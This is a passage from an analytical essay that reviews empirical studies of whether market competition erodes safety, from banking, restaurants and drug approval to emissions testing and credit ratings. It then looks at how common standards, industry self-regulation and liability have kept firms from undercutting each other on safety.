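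The period included two such crises, in 1990–92 and 2007–09. They took up 22 of the 108 quarters from 1984 to 2010, by the dates in Bouwman's lecture slides, *Capital, Liquidity and Prudential Regulation* (2019). A large bank therefore bore the cost of extra capital throughout the period but got most of the benefit in about a fifth of it. A manager who expected to leave before the next crisis had little to gain from the extra capital.

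Bouwman suggests several reasons why strong banks win customers in a crisis. Customers pay more attention to a bank's capital when other banks are failing. A strong bank can keep making loans that weak banks have to refuse, and regulators may be more willing to let it buy failing competitors.

These banks mostly chose how much capital to hold above the legal minimum, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a regulator forces one bank to hold more. When the British regulator required individual banks to hold more, their lending slowed sharply and branches of foreign banks took some of the business. A bank that builds up capital gradually from its profits can avoid this slowdown.

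A bank's size can affect its market share more than its caution does. *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) draws on the accounts of more than 11,000 banks in 17 countries since 1870. Each country's five largest banks tended to take more risk than the rest before crises, and they suffered greater equity losses during them. They still typically gained market share, because small banks failed or merged more often. Governments rescued the largest banks much more often, and depositors at those banks reacted less to losses. Depositors have little reason to leave a risky bank if they expect the government to save it.

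### When customers can see the difference

Diners usually cannot inspect a restaurant's kitchen. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection showing a grade of A, B or C or, for the worst performers, their score. Many of its cities made restaurants display the card. The county had already been inspecting kitchens, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

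Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. After grading began, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C, according to a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, as reported by the Transparency Policy Project. For an average restaurant, with annual revenue of about $260,000, an A was worth almost $15,000.

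Jin and Leslie's more famous finding, that grading cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used hospital records for 1983–2009, while the original study used only five years of data. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness was falling across the region as the outbreak faded. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

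Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in their reply that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, which is the more convincing comparison because it had the same outbreak. The dispute does not affect the revenue figures, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine.

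If both the revenue result and the criticism are right, customers rewarded restaurants for good grades but did not clearly get safer food. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, and some of that rise may be due to more lenient inspectors. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found serious problems with how grading worked. A visible rating gives firms a reason to compete for it, but that competition improves safety only to the extent that the rating measures safety.

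*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found a similar response from customers. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning. Purchase intentions are not sales, but the further drop suggests that how a city presents the scores matters as well as whether it publishes them.

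Crash-test ratings let car buyers compare safety, but their effect on sales is hard to isolate. A car's rating usually changes when its maker redesigns it, and the redesign also changes the price, looks and engine, so higher sales afterwards do not show how much the rating contributed.

### What a recall costs

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) used share prices to estimate that a company's market value fell by about twelve times the recall's direct cost, presumably because investors also expected lost sales and lawsuits. Competitors' shareholders also lost money, so customers did not simply switch to another brand.

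Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, reclassifying some and keeping only those that didn't coincide with other news. They found much weaker evidence of losses. The twelvefold figure is therefore a doubtful guide to ordinary car recalls, many of which are for minor faults.

Withdrawing a product can be very expensive. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Vioxx had earned about $2.5 billion the year before, and Merck's share price fell by more than a quarter in a day. Pfizer's similar drug, Celebrex, could have picked up Merck's patients, but another trial soon linked it to heart problems too, and its sales roughly halved in 2005. Companies that sell similar products partly share a reputation, as airlines do after a crash.

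Even a severe penalty deters a company only if the company expects someone to find the defect. Suppose a recall would cost $120 million and managers put the chance of one at 10%. The expected cost is $12 million, so managers who considered only profit would not spend $20 million on a fix. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, because a conscientious company may find and report faults that another would miss.

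### Do successful firms simply buy more safety?

Filer and Golbe (2003), in *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, used American inspection records from 13 industries between 1972 and 1987 to test whether profitable companies can afford more safety. Higher operating margins went with safer workplaces only among the least profitable companies. A lack of money seems to limit safety at companies that are barely breaking even, as it may have done at the smaller airlines Rose studied.

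An earlier version of the work, Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, covers 5,492 inspections at 793 plants. It measures safety mainly by the number of serious violations, because the injury records had many gaps. The link between margins and violations shrank by about half once Golbe and Filer allowed for differences between industries. All the companies were large and publicly traded, so the results may not apply to small ones.

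The evidence on debt conflicts. Filer and Golbe found that, among companies with low margins, those with more debt had safer workplaces, as measured by safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with debt and when a company runs short of cash, and fall when it receives more cash. The results may differ because violations and injuries measure different things. Filer and Golbe point out that companies in debt may prefer equipment that outsiders can easily check, which could help them pass an inspection without making anyone safer. Their result also depends on the method, since more debt went with more violations until they allowed for lasting differences between plants.

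Both teams' findings imply that success makes companies somewhat safer, at least those short of money. This weakens the evidence on banks, because profitable banks can build up capital more easily. It matters less for restaurants, because Jin and Leslie compared each restaurant with its own past. It cannot explain why safe companies in Oregon survived for less time, because it would make them survive longer. The California study largely avoids the problem because it used random selection.

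Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value drops substantially as its injury rate rises, so owners have some reason to care about safety even when customers don't notice it. Customers rewarded safety most clearly in restaurants, where they could see the difference and would have suffered the harm themselves. None of these studies followed a company that bore a large safety cost alone for years, the case that matters most for a race to the bottom.

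| Study | Could buyers see the difference? | Who was harmed by failures? | What happened to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, inspections | Mostly not | Workers | No detectable loss for inspected firms, but sales could have fallen by up to 8% |
| Pagell and colleagues, injury claims | Mostly not | Workers | Safer firms survived less often; market share not measured |
| Berger and Bouwman, bank capital | Partly, and more so in a crisis | Shareholders, lenders and deposit insurers | Better-capitalised small banks gained share at all times, larger ones mainly in banking crises |
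| Jin and Leslie, hygiene grades | Yes | Customers | Revenue rose 5.7% with an A and fell 1% with a C |
| *Digitizing Disclosure*, scores on Yelp | Yes | Customers | Purchase intentions fell 12% for low scorers relative to others |
| Jarrell and Peltzman, recalls | Only after the recall | Customers and bystanders | Recalling firms and their rivals lost market value, though the car results are disputed; market share not measured |

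## When has competition worn safety down?

Most of the comparisons so far either were inconclusive or found that firms lost little business by being safer. The strongest evidence that competition wears safety down comes mainly from outside the four industries, and concerns scientists racing to publish and inspectors competing for business from the people they inspect.

### Racing to publish first

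Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two teams are often working on the same protein. The team that comes second is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper gets 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

Even that modest penalty gives researchers a reason to hurry. Suppose one more month of work would raise a paper's citations by 2%. The extra month is worthwhile if there is no rival. But coming second reduces citations by 21%, so a researcher with a rival gains by waiting only if the rival has less than about a 10% chance of finishing that month.

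Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether researchers rush. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. For about 20,000 structures, they predicted future citations from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. They compared promising projects (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th).

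About 10% of the promising projects ended in a race between teams, compared with 6% of the others. Researchers finished the promising projects roughly two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

Promising proteins may be harder to work on. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty, the estimate shrank by only 10%. They also looked at publicly funded consortia that try to map as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. The consortia's work was also worse on promising proteins, but by much less. If difficulty alone explains the consortia's drop, competition accounts for the remaining 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this estimate cautious because the consortia may also care a little about being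 first.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that probably nobody was. Those told of a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer quality checks, but only by 3.4%. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and an imaginary project is a weaker test than a real one, but because the groups were assigned at random, differences in project difficulty cannot explain the gap.

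Later researchers recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, which usually meant repeating the whole experiment at around $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Most of the damage was therefore wasted money, whereas a badly designed aircraft may crash before anyone improves the design.

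### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA has no competitors, but since 1992 its reviewers have worked to deadlines. Drug makers agreed to pay fees in return for faster reviews, and the agency promised to decide 90% of applications on time, which meant within six months for the most important drugs and 12 months, later ten, for the rest. If it missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

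*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals bunched just before the review deadlines. An important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992.

An earlier study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had linked these late approvals to safety problems. After the FDA found mistakes in it, Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the data could change the result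 a lot.

The 2012 study covered approvals up to 2007 and also linked deadlines to safety problems. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. But reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would cause more safety problems regardless of when the FDA approved them.

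In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 study still contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in that answer, but Carpenter had already corrected his data once. I think the bunching is established, but the harm remains unproven.

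Some further evidence suggests that haste weakens drug review even without a formal deadline. A Cato Institute research brief (2021) describes laxer screening of drugs approved in the rush at the end of a month or year. It proposes that regulators spread approvals more evenly or recheck some of the drugs they approve in busy periods.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and private garages do the testing. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A loyal customer's repairs are worth far more to the garage than the test fee of $11 or $27.

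Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars fail, that amounts to passing roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

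This effect is small, but it is the effect of one more nearby competitor, not of competition as a whole, since drivers can always go further than 0.2 miles. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older kind of test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed.

Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient in areas with many competing garages. This suggests that the pattern did not arise simply because garages cluster where people look after their cars. The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the memory of the car's computer, which leaves some of its self-checks blank. The rules allowed two blank checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, but only one on newer cars. Each extra competitor raised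 the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

New garages responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones did. Many of the new garages were struggling to survive, and 40% stopped testing within a year. Similarly, among airlines, the link between low profits and accidents was strongest at the smaller carriers.

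Los Angeles restaurants competed for good hygiene grades because diners did not want food poisoning. Drivers taking an emissions test want to pass, and other people breathe the fumes, so telling drivers which garages were most lenient would probably make the problem worse. Ship registries are also tempted to be lenient, since they compete for the shipowners they are supposed to regulate.

### A third credit-rating agency

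Companies that sell bonds pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Investors use the ratings for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business, and many policymakers believed that more competition would make ratings more accurate. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

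Fitch's average market share grew much faster in some industries than others, rising from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 28% to 36% in public administration. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share grew more, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

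The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one version of the analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with good ratings to default within three years when Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely when it had a large one.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that the cause may be reputation. A rating agency that expects high profits for years has a lot to lose if investors stop trusting it. A new competitor reduces those future profits, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation instead of pleasing its current customers. The same could happen in any industry where firms are careful mainly to protect their reputations.

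Fitch might instead have grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn found evidence against this explanation, since companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew. However, Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the overall result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found that it was sensitive to adjustments for industry characteristics. The evidence on garages is stronger because Bennett and colleagues could compare garages that had customers to lose with garages that did not.

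### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a remedy with 473 plants.

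For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors then repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. But it shows that private auditors can do honest work when their income doesn't depend on pleasing the plant.

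### When competition does no such harm

These cases suggest some conditions under which competition is dangerous: companies are rewarded for being first, quality is hard to see, and the people who check it depend for income on the companies they check. No case meets all three. The table also includes American airlines, whose accident rate kept falling after the government allowed them to compete on price.

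| | Reward for being first | Quality hard to see | Checker paid by the checked | Harm from competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes | No, the archive publishes scores | No | Lower quality |
| Emission tests | No | Yes, for the state | Yes | Slightly more false passes |
| Credit ratings | No | Yes, defaults come years later | Yes | Disputed |
| US airlines after 1978 | No | Yes | No | No clear rise in accidents |

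Passengers couldn't judge an airline's safety, yet competition did no obvious damage to it, so hidden quality alone does not seem to be enough for competition to lower standards. It isn't necessary either, since biologists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone can look up a structure's score. Much of the credit went to whoever finished first. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the garages and the consortia also suggest that the reward for cutting corners matters. People doing similar work cut fewer corners where that reward was weak or absent.

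Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that companies did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but the effect was significant only for those facing competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. This deterrent works only if customers find out about the misconduct and object to it, and New York's drivers had no reason to object.

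The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide by itself. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

The cost of complying with a rule also affects whether companies cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that evaded emissions limits, which found that each 1% tightening of the limits raised the probability of cheating by 1.72%, almost twice the effect of competition. Carmakers tended to comply on expensive cars, whose profit margins could cover the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers would hardly notice the loss of performance.

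## How did common standards keep firms from undercutting each other?

New York's garages passed cars that should have failed inspection, because a stricter garage would have lost customers. A common standard can remove that pressure by placing the same burden on every firm. AI companies want the same thing when they call for a joint slowdown. But the standard has to cover every significant competitor, and someone has to enforce it.

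Adding a third identical firm to the two-firm example shows why coverage matters. The safety measure again raises unit cost from 40 to 42.

| Firms that pay for safety | Profit of each firm that pays | Profit of each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 225 |
| One | 182 | 240 |
| Two | 196 | 256 |
| All three | 210 | – |

A firm that pays safety costs alone loses 19% of its profit. If all three firms pay, each loses 7%, but if only two pay, each of those two loses 13%.

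Enforcement matters because if all three firms agree to the measure and one secretly drops it, that firm's profit rises from 210 to 240. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 120, more than half of the 210 the firm earns by complying, to make cheating unprofitable.

Governments and industries have tried to meet these two conditions in different ways.

| | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What happens to a defector |
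|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Basel Committee | National supervisors | No legal penalty, but its banks may meet obstacles abroad |
| Airworthiness | UN aviation agency sets a minimum | The aircraft's home regulator | Other countries can refuse its airlines |
| Drug trials | Regulators and industry associations | Each country's regulator | The regulator can reject the drug |
| Ship safety | UN shipping agency | Country of registration, then port inspectors | The port detains or bans the ship |
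| Rules of a large market | That market's government | The same government | The firm cannot sell there |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Chemical trade association | The company itself | In practice, very little |
| US nuclear operators' institute | The institute | Its staff and other operators | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator |

### Banks and the complaint about Japan

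In the 1980s American bankers complained that Japanese banks were undercutting them. Japan let its banks operate with little capital, which made their funding cheaper. Japanese banks had captured more than a third of international lending, according to Wagster (1996) in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*. When Congress demanded more capital from American banks, the banks objected that this would widen the gap with their Japanese competitors. Congress therefore tied the higher requirements to an international agreement, as the Cato Institute recounts.

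The American banks were like the firm in the two-firm example that pays for safety while its rival does not. Making their Japanese rivals pay too would help the American banks and hurt the Japanese banks.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain published a joint proposal for capital rules. New York and London were the main centres of international banking, so foreign banks could hardly ignore rules that both countries applied. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the other countries agreed only after the United States used this market power to rule out the status quo. On their account, American politicians wanted to solve a domestic problem, and the accord shifted wealth between countries instead of benefiting everyone. Quillin disputes part of this, arguing that Japan had a large say in the final text.

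The 12 countries on the Basel Committee adopted the accord in 1988. It required international banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. GAO's *International Banking* (1991) found that all six countries it studied were applying the accord, although nobody could enforce it as a treaty. Countries also checked on each other. The Federal Reserve Board and Treasury Department's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992), required by a 1991 American law, compared foreign banks' capital standards with the Basel and American ones. Since 2012 the Committee's members have reviewed each other's rules, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*.

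Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) report in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* that the average capital ratio at major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not separate the effect of the rule from pressure by investors, who could now compare banks more easily. The rule does seem to have mattered in Japan. Ito and Sasaki found in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* that, as share prices fell in the early 1990s, banks with lower capital ratios tended to cut lending and issue more of a type of debt that counted as capital.

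The accord was less successful at making competition fair. Wagster estimated that it raised the wealth of Japanese banks' shareholders by 31.63% and had no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere, the opposite of what the American complaint would predict. One rule is unlikely to explain so large a gain, especially while Japanese shares were booming, but the result gives no sign that investors expected Japanese banks to lose their advantage. Scott and Iwahara (1995), in *In Search of a Level Playing Field*, also concluded that the accord had done little to level competition between the United States and Japan, because the two countries' tax and accounting rules and their support for troubled banks still differed. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way. The fall in Japanese share prices may have weakened Japanese banks more than the accord did, because unrealised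 gains on shares had counted towards their capital.

Banks also learned to get around the rule. It required the same capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one, so a bank could take more risk per dollar of capital by selling the solid loans and keeping the shaky ones. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had packaged and sold about $200 billion of loans other than mortgages, although avoiding capital rules was only one of their reasons.

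### Accepting another country's safety checks

Under the mutual recognition rule in the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. This spares an airline from proving its aircraft safe again in every country it flies to, but it also gives a country a reason to issue certificates too easily. The United States and the EU respond by restricting foreign airlines' access. America's FAA assesses foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. The EU publishes a list of airlines it bans.

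The common minimum standard has not made flying equally safe everywhere. In 2000–2007, the risk of death per flight was still about 17 times as high on airlines from the least safe group of developing countries as on airlines from rich countries. Foreign bans are little threat to airlines that fly only domestic routes.

Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistakes. European regulators relied on much of the FAA's work when they accepted the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, they grounded it before the FAA did and carried out their own review before letting it fly again. The review restored some independent checking, but it also repeated work that mutual recognition was supposed to save.

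Drug regulators have kept more control. In 1990 regulators and drug makers' associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common rules for testing medicines. A company can use much of the same evidence in all three markets, but each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve the drug. A lenient regulator therefore cannot win business by offering companies an easier route into the other markets. The United States and the EU do, however, recognise each other's inspections of drug factories.

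### Inspecting ships in port

A shipowner can register a ship in a country the ship never visits. That country earns fees and is responsible for enforcing international safety rules on the ship, so it has a reason to attract owners by being lenient. If only one country tightened enforcement, owners could register their ships elsewhere.

In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled its cargo of oil. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ports across the region can ban a ship they have detained repeatedly. The members also rank registries by how often inspectors detain their ships, and inspect ships from poorly ranked registries more often. Other regions later set up similar systems.

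A lenient registry may still save an owner tax, but it no longer excuses the ship from safety rules in European ports, and ships from badly ranked registries face delays. The port doesn't need the registry's consent because it applies the same rules to every visiting ship. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest registries open to foreign owners, have ranked among the better performers in recent years. That suggests a registry can compete for owners without lax safety, although inspections may not be the only reason these two improved.

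Ships that avoid strict ports escape the system. Since 2022, many old tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have moved to small registries or sailed under false flags. Coastal countries still bear the risk of a spill when these tankers pass.

### The pull of a large market

A government can sometimes spread its standard without any agreement. Carmakers that sell in California must meet its emissions limits, and building one clean model for everyone may be cheaper than building two. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. US law also lets other states adopt California's limits, and more than a dozen have done so.

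The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect", in which a company may apply an EU rule worldwide because making separate products would cost too much. Once it has paid for the change, it has a reason to ask its own government to impose the rule on its local competitors. South Korea, for example, adopted a chemicals law modelled partly on the EU's REACH.

The effect depends on customers staying in the regulated market and on separate versions of the product being expensive to make. For years, carmakers built special versions for California and sold dirtier cars elsewhere. The effect is also stronger for rules about products than for rules about factories, since few of the EU's safety rules for chemical plants apply abroad.

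### Responsible Care

Sometimes companies set a common standard themselves. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

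The trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and reported on their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

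King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, but the gap was not statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. That stricter analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left, so it could have missed a real effect. Members might also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

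A company's reasons for joining can distort such comparisons. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* used conditions at a company's other plants to estimate the effect of membership. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join without directly changing emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. The final paper, published in 2013, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier draft had found no change on average, and an increase of 7–9% in only a few versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced pollution.

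The results for accidents differ from those for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Even without penalties, a programme can teach companies how to avoid losses they would bear themselves.

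The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

Responsible Care may still have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry created a new self-regulatory body. If the programme reassured outsiders without making plants cleaner, it also weakened the pressure on companies to improve.

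### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident anywhere would close every plant. One chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

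Around 2010, a team of about 20 people from INPO and other operators visited each site every two years. INPO graded the site from 1 to 5, then revealed every site's grade to all the chief executives in a private meeting, where the head of a site graded 4 had to explain the grade. The industry's insurer charged sites with good grades less. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, just under $1 million per reactor.

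INPO has no legal authority, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the 1980s, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had been found asleep on the job. The NRC shut the plant down. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

American nuclear plants ran at less than half their capacity on average in the early 1970s and at about 91% in 2010, and they now have far fewer emergency shutdowns. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit. But every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. The record is consistent with INPO working, but researchers can't tell from it how much INPO added.

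Nuclear operators also had less reason to cut corners than most firms, because regulators controlled their electricity prices and taking more risk offered little extra profit. Taylor and Wolak warn that changes in the electricity market have since created new conflicts between safety and profit. INPO is therefore evidence that companies can police each other when they share a danger, but weaker evidence that they would keep doing so under intense competition.

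The arrangement also had drawbacks for the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But it identified about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC issued no safety notice because INPO had already sent the operators its own secret warnings. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

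### How common standards fail

A standard that applies to everyone can still favour large, established companies, as it does in banking and drug development. These companies also help write many of the rules. Competition law is supposed to stop rivals from using agreements on standards against newcomers, but King and Lenox note that it also limits the penalties a trade association can impose, which makes genuine safety agreements harder to enforce.

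Agreements can also set standards too low. The Basel Committee's members were free to demand more than the minimum, but the BIS concedes in its history that banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with too little capital for their debts. The share of Responsible Care's requirements that went beyond regulation fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, according to Quality Digest. That was partly a success, since the law had caught up with the programme, but members were left promising little beyond what the law already required of non-members.

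Even a well-designed standard may not last if a large member leaves. When the United States delayed the final Basel rules on trading risk, the EU and Britain postponed their own versions, although Canada and Japan went ahead. A standard that depends on one big market is also vulnerable to politics there. California needs federal permission to set its own car emissions limits, and in 2025 Congress revoked the permission for its rule phasing out new petrol cars. California sued, but in the meantime the states that had copied the rule lost the legal basis for enforcing it.

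## How did liability, insurance and public purchasing reward safety?

A common standard makes every firm pay for safety. Courts, insurers and large customers can instead give a single firm a reason to pay for it even if its rivals do not, by changing what the firm gains from being careful.

### Liability and the limits of a firm's assets

A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But it cannot lose more than it owns, because it goes bankrupt first. A safety measure is therefore worth this much to the firm each year:

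fall in the probability of harm × the smaller of the damage and the firm's assets

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a safety measure cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the measure prevents $50 million of harm a year, but a firm with $1 billion in assets saves only $5 million a year because it can't lose more than it owns.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such firms take too little care and enter businesses they should stay out of. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

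The problem is milder where courts hold a firm liable only if it was careless. The firm in the example would then avoid its whole expected payment by adopting the measure, so it would spend up to $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion) on it. That is still far below $50 million, and the rule requires courts to know how much care was reasonable.

A large company can pay for most accidents it might cause, and would fall short only if the harm were enormous. Small firms would be unable to pay much more often. Rogers found that large makers of medical devices responded most to a greater threat of lawsuits, which fits this pattern.

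### Small aircraft after 1994

Liability can also be expensive without rewarding much safety. Until 1994, accident victims could sue American makers of small planes over any aircraft the companies had ever built. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been in business since around 1930, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Annual sales of new planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994.

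Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame lawsuits for most of this decline. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they estimate cut sales by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes instead, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% in 1981–2000. A recession and the loss of a tax break also hurt sales in those years, so lawsuits may have caused less of the decline than they claim. But it is plausible that people keep using older and more dangerous products when liability makes new ones too expensive.

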